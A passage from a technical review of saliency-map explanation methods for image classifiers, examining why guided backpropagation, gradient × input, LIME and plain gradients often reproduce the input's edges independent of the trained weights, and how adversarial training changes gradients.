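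The argument that a trained network's map ignores the class is less rigorous than the theorem. Nie and colleagues found that two randomly chosen neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 had nearly the same histogram of weights. They infer that the backward pass gives almost the same picture from either neuron, and so from any mixture of them. But two neurons can have identical histograms and still have their large weights on different parts of the image. The distances between maps for different logits, from the previous section, are more convincing. In the trained network, guided backpropagation maps varied even less with the logit than DeconvNet's, though they looked cleaner.

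Nie and colleagues also tested this with an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. They changed a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 called it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, so they don't explain why the network gave either answer. The gradient map changed a lot, which Nie and colleagues take as evidence that it depends on the class. That inference is weaker, because Smilkov and colleagues had found that gradient maps can change sharply between images that look identical.

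Nie and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers. Its maps also had a grid-like texture, and they conjecture that the skip connections cause it.

### RectGrad, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition

Zheng and colleagues extend the result to three other methods. RectGrad lets a signal through a unit only if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in the version they study, divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the same rule in the hidden layers and a different rule at the input layer.

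They group these methods with guided backpropagation under what they call the negative filtering rule. A method follows the rule if it removes terms from the backward pass and this increases the inner product between the result and the activations of the layer below. To check this for guided backpropagation, let $A$ be the vector of those activations and $r_i$ the signal at unit $i$. The unit adds $r_i\,(w_i \cdot A)$ to the inner product. An active unit has $w_i \cdot A > 0$, so its term is negative exactly when $r_i$ is negative. Guided backpropagation drops these negative terms, which makes the total larger. In the example with eight vectors, the inner product with the input rose from 1 to 1.71.

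Their first theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. If there are enough filters and the weights are isotropic, meaning that they favour no direction, any method that follows the rule returns an approximation of the input. Independent Gaussian weights are isotropic, so Nie and colleagues' setting is a special case. The proof relies only on this symmetry, which makes the parts of the filters perpendicular to the input cancel.

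The first proof assumes that the backward signal is independent of the activations. In a network with several layers, this assumption fails once one layer has aligned the signal with its activations. The second theorem therefore compares two kinds of backward signal, one exactly proportional to the activations and one random. If the layer's weight vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the proportional signal gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as the random signal does. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that alignment builds up from layer to layer.

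The conclusion goes somewhat further than the theorem, which covers only the two extremes, while the signal a real layer receives is partly aligned. The conditions of the two theorems are also hard to meet together. The first theorem requires many filters, but a layer can't have more mutually perpendicular filters than each filter has inputs.

The evidence for the build-up is mainly experimental. Using VGG-16 and ImageNet's validation images, Zheng and colleagues started with the plain gradient and replaced its backward rule one layer at a time, from the logits down. Input alignment rose as they replaced more layers, whether they used guided backpropagation, RectGrad or the LRP rule. Alignment was much higher with random weights than with trained ones. This agrees with the theory, because the trained weights were less perpendicular and varied more in length.

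They then tested the role of isotropy with three kinds of random weights. Gaussian weights and weights drawn uniformly from a ring are isotropic. Weights drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 fill a square, whose corners make them favour some directions. The Gaussian and ring weights gave similar alignment, while the square distribution gave clearly worse alignment and distorted the colours.

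Zheng and colleagues treat this as evidence against the older theory, which they say predicts that Gaussian weights do best. But Nie and colleagues only proved that Gaussian weights are sufficient, and their theorem doesn't cover other distributions. The size of the gap is also a little surprising, because a sum of many independent weights behaves almost like a Gaussian whatever distribution they come from. Something besides isotropy may have contributed.

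*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) gives a rival account for the LRP-type rules, in which a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, which sends every signal in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by deleting weights in the top layers instead of randomising them. In the fully connected layers, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. The maps lost much more of their content than they did after randomisation, so these methods do respond to some changes in the top layers. This may be weaker evidence against the rank-one account than it looks, because the theorem excludes matrices with all-zero or mutually perpendicular columns, and deleting most of the weights can produce both.

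### Information used, or importance?

If guided backpropagation returns a filtered copy of the image, people have been misreading its maps. Zheng and colleagues propose that the maps show the input information the model used in its decision, not how important each pixel was. On this reading, a bright line in the map means the line passed through the network, and negative values are as much a part of the filtered image as positive ones.

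This reading helps explain why randomising the top layers barely changes the map, since new random weights there still align the signal with the activations below. It also offers a reason why these maps often do well in tests that delete the highest-scoring pixels. Those pixels feed many active neurons, so deleting them disrupts the network.

Guided backpropagation maps may also help identify predictions that are likely to be wrong. Zheng and colleagues rescaled each map to the brightness range of its original image and gave it to the classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. They then compared the evidence for the predicted class with the evidence from the original image. It stayed about the same for one group of images and changed a great deal for the other, where the classifier made more mistakes. The usual procedure, deleting low-scoring pixels, separated right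 from wrong predictions less well.

This link between the maps and the model's behaviour is real, but it arose when the model processed the maps. Zheng and colleagues did not feed in Sobel maps of the same images. A classifier that recognises a bird from its guided backpropagation map might also recognise it from an ordinary edge map.

The theorems also don't justify the word "used". They show only that a map resembles the input, and the resemblance is closest in a random network, which has learned nothing to base a decision on. For trained networks, the evidence is experimental. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, explicitly lists guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the weights as an empirical result rather than a formal theorem. It concludes that such a map cannot, on its own, support strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

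In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps leave out what a logit doesn't depend on. They placed two small patches on a background of noise and optimised the pixels to make one patch raise logit A and the other raise logit B while leaving logit A unchanged, whether or not the first patch was there. A faithful map for logit A should give the second patch no credit. They scored the credit it received, with 0 as the ideal, and averaged the scores over 1,000 such images. Guided backpropagation scored 0.704, compared with 0.135 for Grad-CAM and 0.047 for extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output. The plain gradient did worse, at 0.835, so this failure isn't limited to methods that redraw the image.

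Another of their tests used a patch that affected one output but not another. Guided backpropagation assigned the patch almost the same credit for both outputs, with a correlation of 0.979 across images, compared with 0.050 for Grad-CAM.

Someone who accepts the "information used" reading could fairly reply that the network did use the second patch, for logit B. But then the map shows what got through the network for any purpose, so it doesn't explain why logit A was high.

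The difference matters most when people look for shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks to rely on an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag printed on an X-ray, and trained others without the cue. To check reliance, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. They tested four saliency methods, including guided backpropagation, and found that such methods can wrongly indicate reliance on a cue that the network ignores. For guided backpropagation, the theory gives a likely reason. A printed tag consists almost entirely of sharp edges, which the early layers let through whether or not the later layers use them.

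## How do multiplication and segmentation put the image into the map?

Guided backpropagation redraws the image by filtering signals at the ReLUs. Gradient × input takes a shorter route, since it multiplies the gradient by the image itself. A pixel with the value zero therefore gets a score of zero, whatever the network computed. This table shows six pixels and two unrelated gradients, with made-up numbers:

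| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Gradient A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient B | −2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Image × A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −9 | 2 |
| Image × B | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 18 | −6 |

Both products are zero at the three black pixels. At the other three pixels they have opposite signs, but displaying absolute values hides this, and both maps then light up exactly where the image does. The rank correlation between the products is −0.94 for signed values and +0.81 for absolute values. Without the black pixels, the correlation of the absolute values is −0.5, so the apparent agreement came entirely from the shared zeros.

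On a large image the effect follows a simple formula. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels is black and the absolute scores of the others are unrelated between the two maps. The rank correlation of the absolute scores is then

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}$$

which is 0.86 when half the image is black and 0.98 when 80% of it is. In *A Note About* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern with pairs of random vectors. They also point out that nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black, consists of black pixels.

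### Multiplying a photograph by noise

Photographs usually have few pixels at exactly zero, but multiplication still makes the map resemble the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same ImageNet photograph by each of two random vectors, used in place of gradients, and compared the results. The photograph dominated both products, even when the vectors differed drastically. They concluded that gradient × input could mostly return the image when the gradient looks like noise, as it tends to.

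A short calculation shows why. If the random factors $u_i$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute score at pixel $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i u_i| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;|x_i|$$

In a patch of uniform brightness, the randomness averages out and the patch looks as bright in the map as in the photograph, unless the scores are signed, in which case they average to zero.

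Single pixels match less well. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $\log|x_i|$ across the image. For two independent random vectors, the correlation between the logarithms of the absolute scores is $s^2/(s^2 + \pi^2/8)$. That gives 0.17 for a fairly flat image with $s = 0.5$ and 0.45 for a higher-contrast one with $s = 1$. The correlation depends only on the image's contrast, not on the size of the random vectors. Two maps can therefore look like the same photograph even though their scores at individual pixels are only weakly correlated.

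The submitted version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper showed this effect on MNIST, and a reviewer doubted that it would hold for photographs. The published version reports it on ImageNet. The reviewer also objected more generally that gradient × input gives the value zero a special role. Zero means no ink in a drawing of a digit, but it means black in a photograph, and it isn't clear why black should count for less than grey or white.

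The way the software codes the pixels also determines which brightness counts as zero. For the strip 10, 10, 10, 60, 60, 60 with a gradient of 1 at every pixel, gradient × input returns the strip, including the step. If the software first subtracts 35 from each pixel, the product is −25 on the left and 25 on the right, and taking absolute values removes the step.

### Digits from a network trained on random labels

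Adebayo and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels and made saliency maps for a test image of a 0. The gradient map looked very different from that of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient × input and integrated gradients maps also changed, particularly in sign, but the shape of the 0 was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. They saw similar effects on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

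The reviewer who objected to the role of zero wasn't fully convinced by this test. A network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise them, and it could do so using the same features that are useful for recognising digits, so even a faithful method might return similar maps for the two networks. That is a fair objection to the test in general, but for gradient × input on MNIST, the multiplication is enough to explain the result, because the background scores zero for any network and only the strokes can have nonzero scores.

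A sparse image on a black background is therefore the worst case. Most of the map is fixed at zero before the network runs, and the remaining pixels are exactly the object. These zeros can also hide evidence the network uses. For example, a network could rely heavily on the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, but the gap is black, so gradient × input always gives it a score of zero.

### What the multiplication is for

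A linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, shows why anyone would multiply by the image in the first place. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so the image can't affect a gradient map at all, and randomising the weights turns the map into noise. Integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot w$$

because the gradient is $w$ all along the path from the baseline $x'$. (The 2018 paper prints an extra factor of one half here, a slip that would make the scores add up to only half the change in output.) With random weights, this map is a noisy version of the image.

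The gradient therefore looks better in a randomisation test. But the integrated gradients scores, unlike the gradient's, satisfy completeness, since they add up to $w \cdot (x - x')$, the whole change in output. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 0. Brightening it would raise the output by 3 per unit, so 3 is the right score for sensitivity. But at its current value it adds nothing to the output, so 0 is the right score for its contribution relative to black.

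The multiplier does the same job in a deep network, as the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes clear. When the image moves along the path from $x'$ to $x$, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ shows that the integrated gradients scores sum to the total change. Without the factor $x_i - x'_i$, the scores would no longer sum to that change.

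However, every score now depends on the baseline. The same survey warns that using a black baseline conflates being important to the model with being different from zero. With a white baseline, the gap in the 3 could get a nonzero score, but the fully white strokes would score zero. Using many training images as baselines and averaging the results avoids most of these guaranteed zeros, though a corner that is black in every digit image still scores zero.

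### Does the display hide the difference?

Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the logits down, and remade the saliency maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They could still make out the bird in the gradient × input and integrated gradients maps after randomising several blocks of layers. The rank correlation of absolute scores, SSIM and HOG similarity all reflected this resemblance to the original maps, but the rank correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

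Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, had already blamed this kind of result on how researchers display and compare the maps. In their reply to the earlier workshop paper, they tested integrated gradients on 50 MNIST digits. When they compared only the non-black pixels, the rank correlation of absolute scores dropped sharply after they randomised the output layer, and levelled off at around 0.4. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero.

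They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. As they randomised the network, the scores on parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's scores ran along entire strokes, whereas the randomised networks' scores were disjointed. The maps also didn't show the scale of the scores, because the software stretches every map to the same range of brightness. The sum of the scores approached zero as the randomisation went on, but the pictures stayed just as bright.

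The point about signs is the strongest part of this defence, since the scores do change. But signs don't fully explain the Inception v3 result, because Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG similarity on signed maps and still found them similar. Wherever the image is close to zero, both maps are too, which probably raises their SSIM. A viewer also usually has only one map, so someone who sees red and blue strokes on an 8 can't tell that another network would have swapped the colours.

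The point about scale is true but adds little. By completeness, the scores sum to the difference between two logits, so anyone can see that the sum has collapsed by reading the logits, without making a map.

The correlation of 0.4 is perhaps the most useful number in the exchange. To explain it, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424 on the pixels that weren't black. This measures the input-structure confound directly, because no network was involved and the correlation comes from the brightness of the strokes alone.

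Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the workshop paper hadn't shown these methods to be untrustworthy. They did not try to show that the methods are trustworthy, and they said that more work was needed on how viewers interpret the maps.

### Taking the multiplier out

In their reply, they treat the multiplier as part of the formula. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier $x - x'$. Removing it leaves only the average gradient along the path. They then randomised an Inception network from the top down. From the third layer on, the maps without the multiplier looked random, while the usual maps did not. The SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half as high without the multiplier.

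On MNIST networks with shuffled labels, the usual maps kept the structure of the input, while the maps without the multiplier kept almost none of it. This is better evidence than the random-vector experiment because the gradients came from real networks and only one factor changed. But the signed rank correlation was close to zero both with and without the multiplier, so the multiplier affects how the map looks much more than the order of its signed scores.

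Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on text, with a BERT language model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Randomisation changed the maps with or without the multiplier. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers with no visible shape, so the multiplier has no such shape to add to the map. The software also adds up the scores over that list, so positive and negative scores cancel.

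They recommend making the map with and without the multiplier and comparing the two. The comparison shows how much of the map's appearance comes from the multiplier, but it doesn't make the map without it a better explanation, because the two maps measure different things.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, show this difference without images. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather research. Because they knew the equations, they could put the true derivatives into the formula for each kind of method. The network's gradient agreed with the true derivatives, and its gradient × input agreed with the true derivatives multiplied by the input. But the two kinds of score were almost uncorrelated with each other, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02 for signed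 scores and at most 0.35 for absolute values.

So gradient × input is more than a gradient with the image pasted over it, and the two methods can both be right. But the experiment doesn't show that people want the contribution, or that zero is a sensible baseline. In the original Lorenz coordinates, the system never reaches the state where all three variables are zero.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) makes the same distinction between sensitivity and contribution for hidden channels. It computes a sensitivity map for a group of channels, then multiplies it by the input to get a contribution map, whose values sum to the group's contribution to the output. To show which features the group responds to, the paper masks the original image with the contribution map. This uses the image twice, once as a factor in the map and once as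 the picture being masked, so we should expect the result to be recognisable.

Dropping gradient × input in favour of a more principled method may not avoid the problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method with three popular properties: it satisfies completeness, a pixel that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For a smooth model $f$ and any chosen point $x_0$, they prove that such a method must return

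$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder is zero if the model is linear, and they bound it by a quantity that grows with the model's curvature and the number of pixels. They suggest that all such methods may therefore share the known problems of gradient × input, including its tendency to behave like an edge detector.

The "may" is important because the remainder could easily be larger than the first term. Even a 224×224 colour image has so many values that the bound is very loose. A ReLU network also has kinks, so the theorem applies to it only through smoothed copies, and the closer a copy is to the network, the more sharply it curves at the kinks.

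### Lines under a blob

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map instead of by the image. Suppose the guided backpropagation map has lines at three places, each with a score of 9. A Grad-CAM map that weights these places 1, 0.5 and 0 gives 9, 4.5 and 0. If randomising the top layers changes the weights to 0, 0.5 and 1, the result is 0, 4.5 and 9. Different lines are bright, but they are still at the same three places.

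The formula therefore implies that the Grad-CAM factor can show roughly where the network's evidence lies, while the crisp detail inside the blob adds little about the class. The experimental evidence is a little less certain, because another reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel. One corner had a nonzero score even though Grad-CAM gave it no weight. If that reviewer was right, both sets of maps showed guided backpropagation, and those figures did not test Guided Grad-CAM.

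### Borders that come from the segmentation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which doesn't use gradients, brings in the image before it runs the classifier. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the method. LIME first cuts the image into superpixels, small patches of similar colour. It then makes about 1,000 copies of the image, each with random patches switched off, and records the classifier's output for each copy. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are on. Users typically look at the five patches with the highest positive coefficients.

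The borders between patches tend to follow edges in the photograph, and the classifier has no influence on them, so even random scores would produce neat shapes. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 patches in an average photograph. If a bird covers 15 of them, five patches chosen at random will include at least one of the bird's patches 78% of the time. Wherever that patch meets the background, its border will probably follow the bird's outline.

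The choice of segmentation algorithm can also change the explanation. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared LIME's usual algorithm, Quick-Shift, with three others on biological images. The areas LIME selected varied strongly between algorithms. Those selected with Quick-Shift agreed least with the areas a human had marked, and those selected with Compact-Watershed agreed most. Changing the segmentation can therefore make a LIME map more plausible without any change to the classifier.

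LIME has a multiplier too, although it is less obvious. For a linear model with weights $w_u$, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the score of patch $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{patch } j} w_u\,(x_u - r_u)$$

where $r_u$ is the value that replaces pixel $u$ when LIME switches the patch off. This is gradient × input, measured from the replacement image and added up over the patch. In one demonstration on an MNIST digit, the model had large weights in the lower right corner, where a patch was entirely black. With black as the replacement, LIME gave that patch a score of zero.

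By default, LIME replaces each patch with its own average colour. A patch of uniform colour then looks the same on or off, so it scores about zero even if the classifier depends on that colour. Like an edge detector, LIME in this setting gives little information about smooth areas.

For deep networks the formula is only approximate. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's top five patches with the top five from integrated gradients summed over the same patches. They scored the overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. The score was 0.99 for a simple network with one hidden layer but 0.35 for Inception v3, where chance would give about 0.05.

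XRAI cuts the image into regions, adds up the integrated gradients scores inside each region, and divides by the region's area, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. The brightness of its maps therefore depends partly on the multiplier in integrated gradients, and the borders come from the segmentation.

### LIME maps from the wrong model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested LIME on wrong models. They took 190 Fashion MNIST images and made maps with a network trained on those clothes. Then they made maps of the same images with networks trained for other tasks, and compared each pair. The test included KernelSHAP, which, like LIME, fits a simple model around the image. The SSIM scores were:

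| Method | Network for digits | Network for birds and dogs | Network for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gradient × input | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

LIME maps of clothes from a network trained only to tell birds from dogs looked fairly similar to those from the right network. The rank correlations for LIME were much lower, at −0.01, 0.18 and 0.005, so the two networks' maps ranked the pixels quite differently. With two of the three wrong networks, LIME maps also changed more than gradient × input maps did. Segmentation may keep maps looking alike, but on this evidence no more than multiplication does.

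One result from the same tests favours LIME. The researchers trained a network on images in which birds always appeared against sky and dogs against bamboo. The network learned the backgrounds, and the LIME maps, like those of the other methods, gave weight to them.

These SSIM scores lack a good baseline. For another of their tests, Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar a map is to pure noise, but noise has no patches. Randomly scoring LIME's own patches would show how much of the 0.46 to 0.72 comes from the segmentation alone.

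The plain gradient is the hardest entry in the table to explain. It uses neither multiplication by the image nor segments, but its maps from wrong networks were almost as similar to the right maps as those of gradient × input were.

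## Why can a plain gradient show edges?

None of the three mechanisms described so far applies to the plain gradient, which lets negative signals through, does not multiply by the image, and uses no segments. Its maps can still contain edges, even when the network has only one filter.

### One filter, one ReLU, one sum

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get a single output $f(x)$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it isn't. For a pixel away from the border, the gradient is

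$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-m}\; w_{km}$$

This sum does not include the pixel's own brightness. For a given filter, the gradient depends only on nine on/off states, so it can take at most 512 different values. In a flat region, all nine states are the same at every pixel, so the gradient is too. Near an edge, some units switch and the gradient changes.

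In one dimension we can check this by hand. Take the filter (−1, 0, 1) and the pixels 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, and suppose the strip continues at the same brightness on both sides. Each unit subtracts the pixel on its left from the pixel on its right. A pixel therefore feeds the unit on its left with weight +1 and the unit on its right with weight −1, and its gradient is $a_{i-1} - a_{i+1}$. Adebayo and colleagues count a unit at exactly zero as active, which gives:

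| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter response | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is zero except at the four pixels around the step. If the strip rises from 1 to 5 instead, the two responses at the step are +4, every unit is active, and the gradient is zero throughout. The filter therefore decides which edges appear. (So does the treatment of zero. PyTorch, a common software library, counts a unit at exactly zero as inactive, and then the falling step vanishes and the rising one shows up as −1, −1, 1, 1.)

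This is a cruder edge detector than Sobel's. A drop from 5 to 4 produces the same 1, 1, −1, −1 as a drop from 5 to 1, because only the sign of the response matters. In a nearly flat patch of a photograph, where this filter's response is close to zero, faint noise is enough to switch units on and off, so a clear sky would look speckled.

### What happens in a deeper network

In any ReLU network, as in the one-layer network, the image affects the gradient only through which units are active and, if the network uses max pooling, which positions hold the maximum. The final sum in the one-layer network sends the same signal, 1, back to every unit, but the upper layers of a real classifier send a different signal to each unit. With random weights, those signals are as often negative as positive.

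Suppose the eight units above receive the signals 2, −1, 3, 1, −2, 1, −1, 2. The gradient at positions 2 to 7 is then −1, −1, 3, −1, 1, −1. The pattern of active units still contains the step, but it can't be seen in the map. This fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that the gradient of a random network looks like noise. It also explains why the gradient can pass the randomisation test even though the one-layer version shows edges.

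Adebayo and colleagues were careful here. They proved the one-layer case and wrote only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to stacked convolutional layers.

Adebayo and colleagues were more confident that the architecture itself matters. They describe it as a prior, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so identical patches produce identical responses, and the responses keep the layout of the photograph. Earlier researchers had found that random convolutional filters produce features useful for classification. Another example is the deep image prior of Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, in which a network starts with random weights and learns to reproduce one damaged photograph. It tends to fit regular shapes before it fits the damage, so stopping early gives a cleaner picture without any other training images.

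So a map that ignores the trained weights may still contain information about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues would use such a map only where knowing the architecture is enough, and not to find out what a particular classifier has learned.

### A block with no information

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients in a trained network are the ones that matter most to its prediction. They built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels mattered.

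Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks of 28×28 pixels. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is also the label. The null block contains the same square crossed by lines in both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. A map that ranks pixels by importance should therefore leave the null block dark.

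The gradient maps of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary fully connected network highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked pixels fell in the null block, where a random ranking would put half of them. The share was significantly larger for ordinary networks than for adversarially trained ones, which had learned to withstand small changes to the image designed to mislead them. The maps of the adversarially trained networks showed the digit and suppressed the square.

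A control experiment suggests that this is not the input-structure confound again, even though the square consists entirely of lines. Shah and colleagues trained ordinary networks on BlockMNIST-Top, a version of the dataset in which the digit is always in the top block. The gradient maps then highlighted the digit but not the square. The square has exactly the same edges in both datasets, so edges alone can't explain why it was highlighted in the first one. The difference is that, in the first dataset, other images had a digit in that place.

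They use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient highlights places that carry no class information in the image at hand but do in other training images. Leakage relies on the network treating the two positions separately. The ResNet-18 evidently did this, although a convolutional network might not be expected to. Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top scored 100% with the digit on top and only about 55% with the digit at the bottom.

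The result held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits at once. Shah and colleagues checked whether the bright null block was left over from the random initial weights. The gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them, so the leakage came from training.

### Why the gradient leaks

A smaller version of the dataset, also by Shah and colleagues, makes the mechanism clear. Each input is a list of ten numbers, nine of which are zero. The nonzero number is the label, +1 or −1, and its position varies among the first five. The last five numbers are always zero, so they carry no information about the label.

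Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly. The gradient of that sum is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, whichever of the five contains the signal. Any linear model has the same gradient for every input, so its gradient can't single out the number with the signal. A network with a hidden layer could in principle highlight only that number. But Shah and colleagues proved that, in the limit of a very wide hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is also spread equally over all the places where a signal can occur. Their trained networks behaved the same way.

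The gradient is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because raising any of the first five numbers would raise the output. Similarly, drawing part of a digit over the square in BlockMNIST could change the prediction. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they object that people read a saliency map as a statement about the image in front of them and would conclude that the network relies on the square.

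Multiplying by the input removes the leakage in the list of ten numbers, since the other four candidates are zero. It doesn't work in BlockMNIST, where the square's lines are not zero. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all leaked there too. When the digit was always on top, all of them highlighted the digit, although layer-wise relevance propagation also highlighted the square in the ResNet-18. Even guided backpropagation left the square dark, so its maps don't always show every edge in the image.

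The list of ten numbers also shows why adversarial training might help. Suppose an adversary may change each number by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used. If the signal is +1, lowering the first five numbers by 0.35 each brings their sum to 1 − 1.75 = −0.75, so the simple sum gives the wrong answer. A network that counts only the part of each number beyond ±0.5 still gives the right answer, because 0.65 is above the threshold and −0.35 is too small to count. On the original input, this second network's gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else.

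Adversarial training did produce a gradient of this kind in Shah and colleagues' experiment. They conjecture that adversarial training favours networks with such thresholds. They proved that the gradient of one particular classifier of this type picks out the signal, but they did not prove that training produces that classifier.

### Why adversarial training changes the gradient

In adversarial training, each step first searches for the small change $\delta$ to the image that increases the loss $L$ (the training error) the most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. If the adversary can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is small, then

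$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

because the adversary's best move is to push every pixel in the direction that hurts. Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with a charge on the gradient at every pixel. Sensitivity to a pixel survives only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself.

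In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues reported an unexpected benefit of this training. The gradients of robust networks, which withstand such changes, followed the shapes people see in an image, whereas those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Researchers now call gradients that follow these shapes "perceptually aligned". They also appear in networks trained to withstand random noise or trained with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient.

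The penalty explains why these maps are sparse, since penalties on sums of absolute values are known to set many entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument rigorous for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. As the amount of data and the network width grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, an objective closely related to adversarial training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances a small average sum of absolute gradients against low complexity.

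Sparsity only partly explains why the gradient shows edges, since a few bright pixels could be anywhere. The sparsity argument also depends on limiting the adversary's change to each pixel separately. If the limit is instead on the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, training penalizes the gradient's length, which doesn't particularly push its values to zero. Shah and colleagues got clean maps with that kind of training too.

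### Four accounts of the outlines

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the outlines by input alignment. A linear classifier with two classes decides by the sign of $z \cdot x$, and its gradient is $z$. The distance from image $x$ to the nearest point where the decision changes is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|z\cdot x|}{\lVert z\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\alpha(z,x)|$$

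where $\alpha$ is the input alignment. For the two-pixel image (3, 4), a classifier with $z = (1, 0)$ has a distance of 3, and one with $z = (0.6, 0.8)$ has a distance of 5, the most possible. The second gradient is a scaled copy of the image. For a linear classifier, then, being robust on an image and having a gradient that looks like the image are the same thing.

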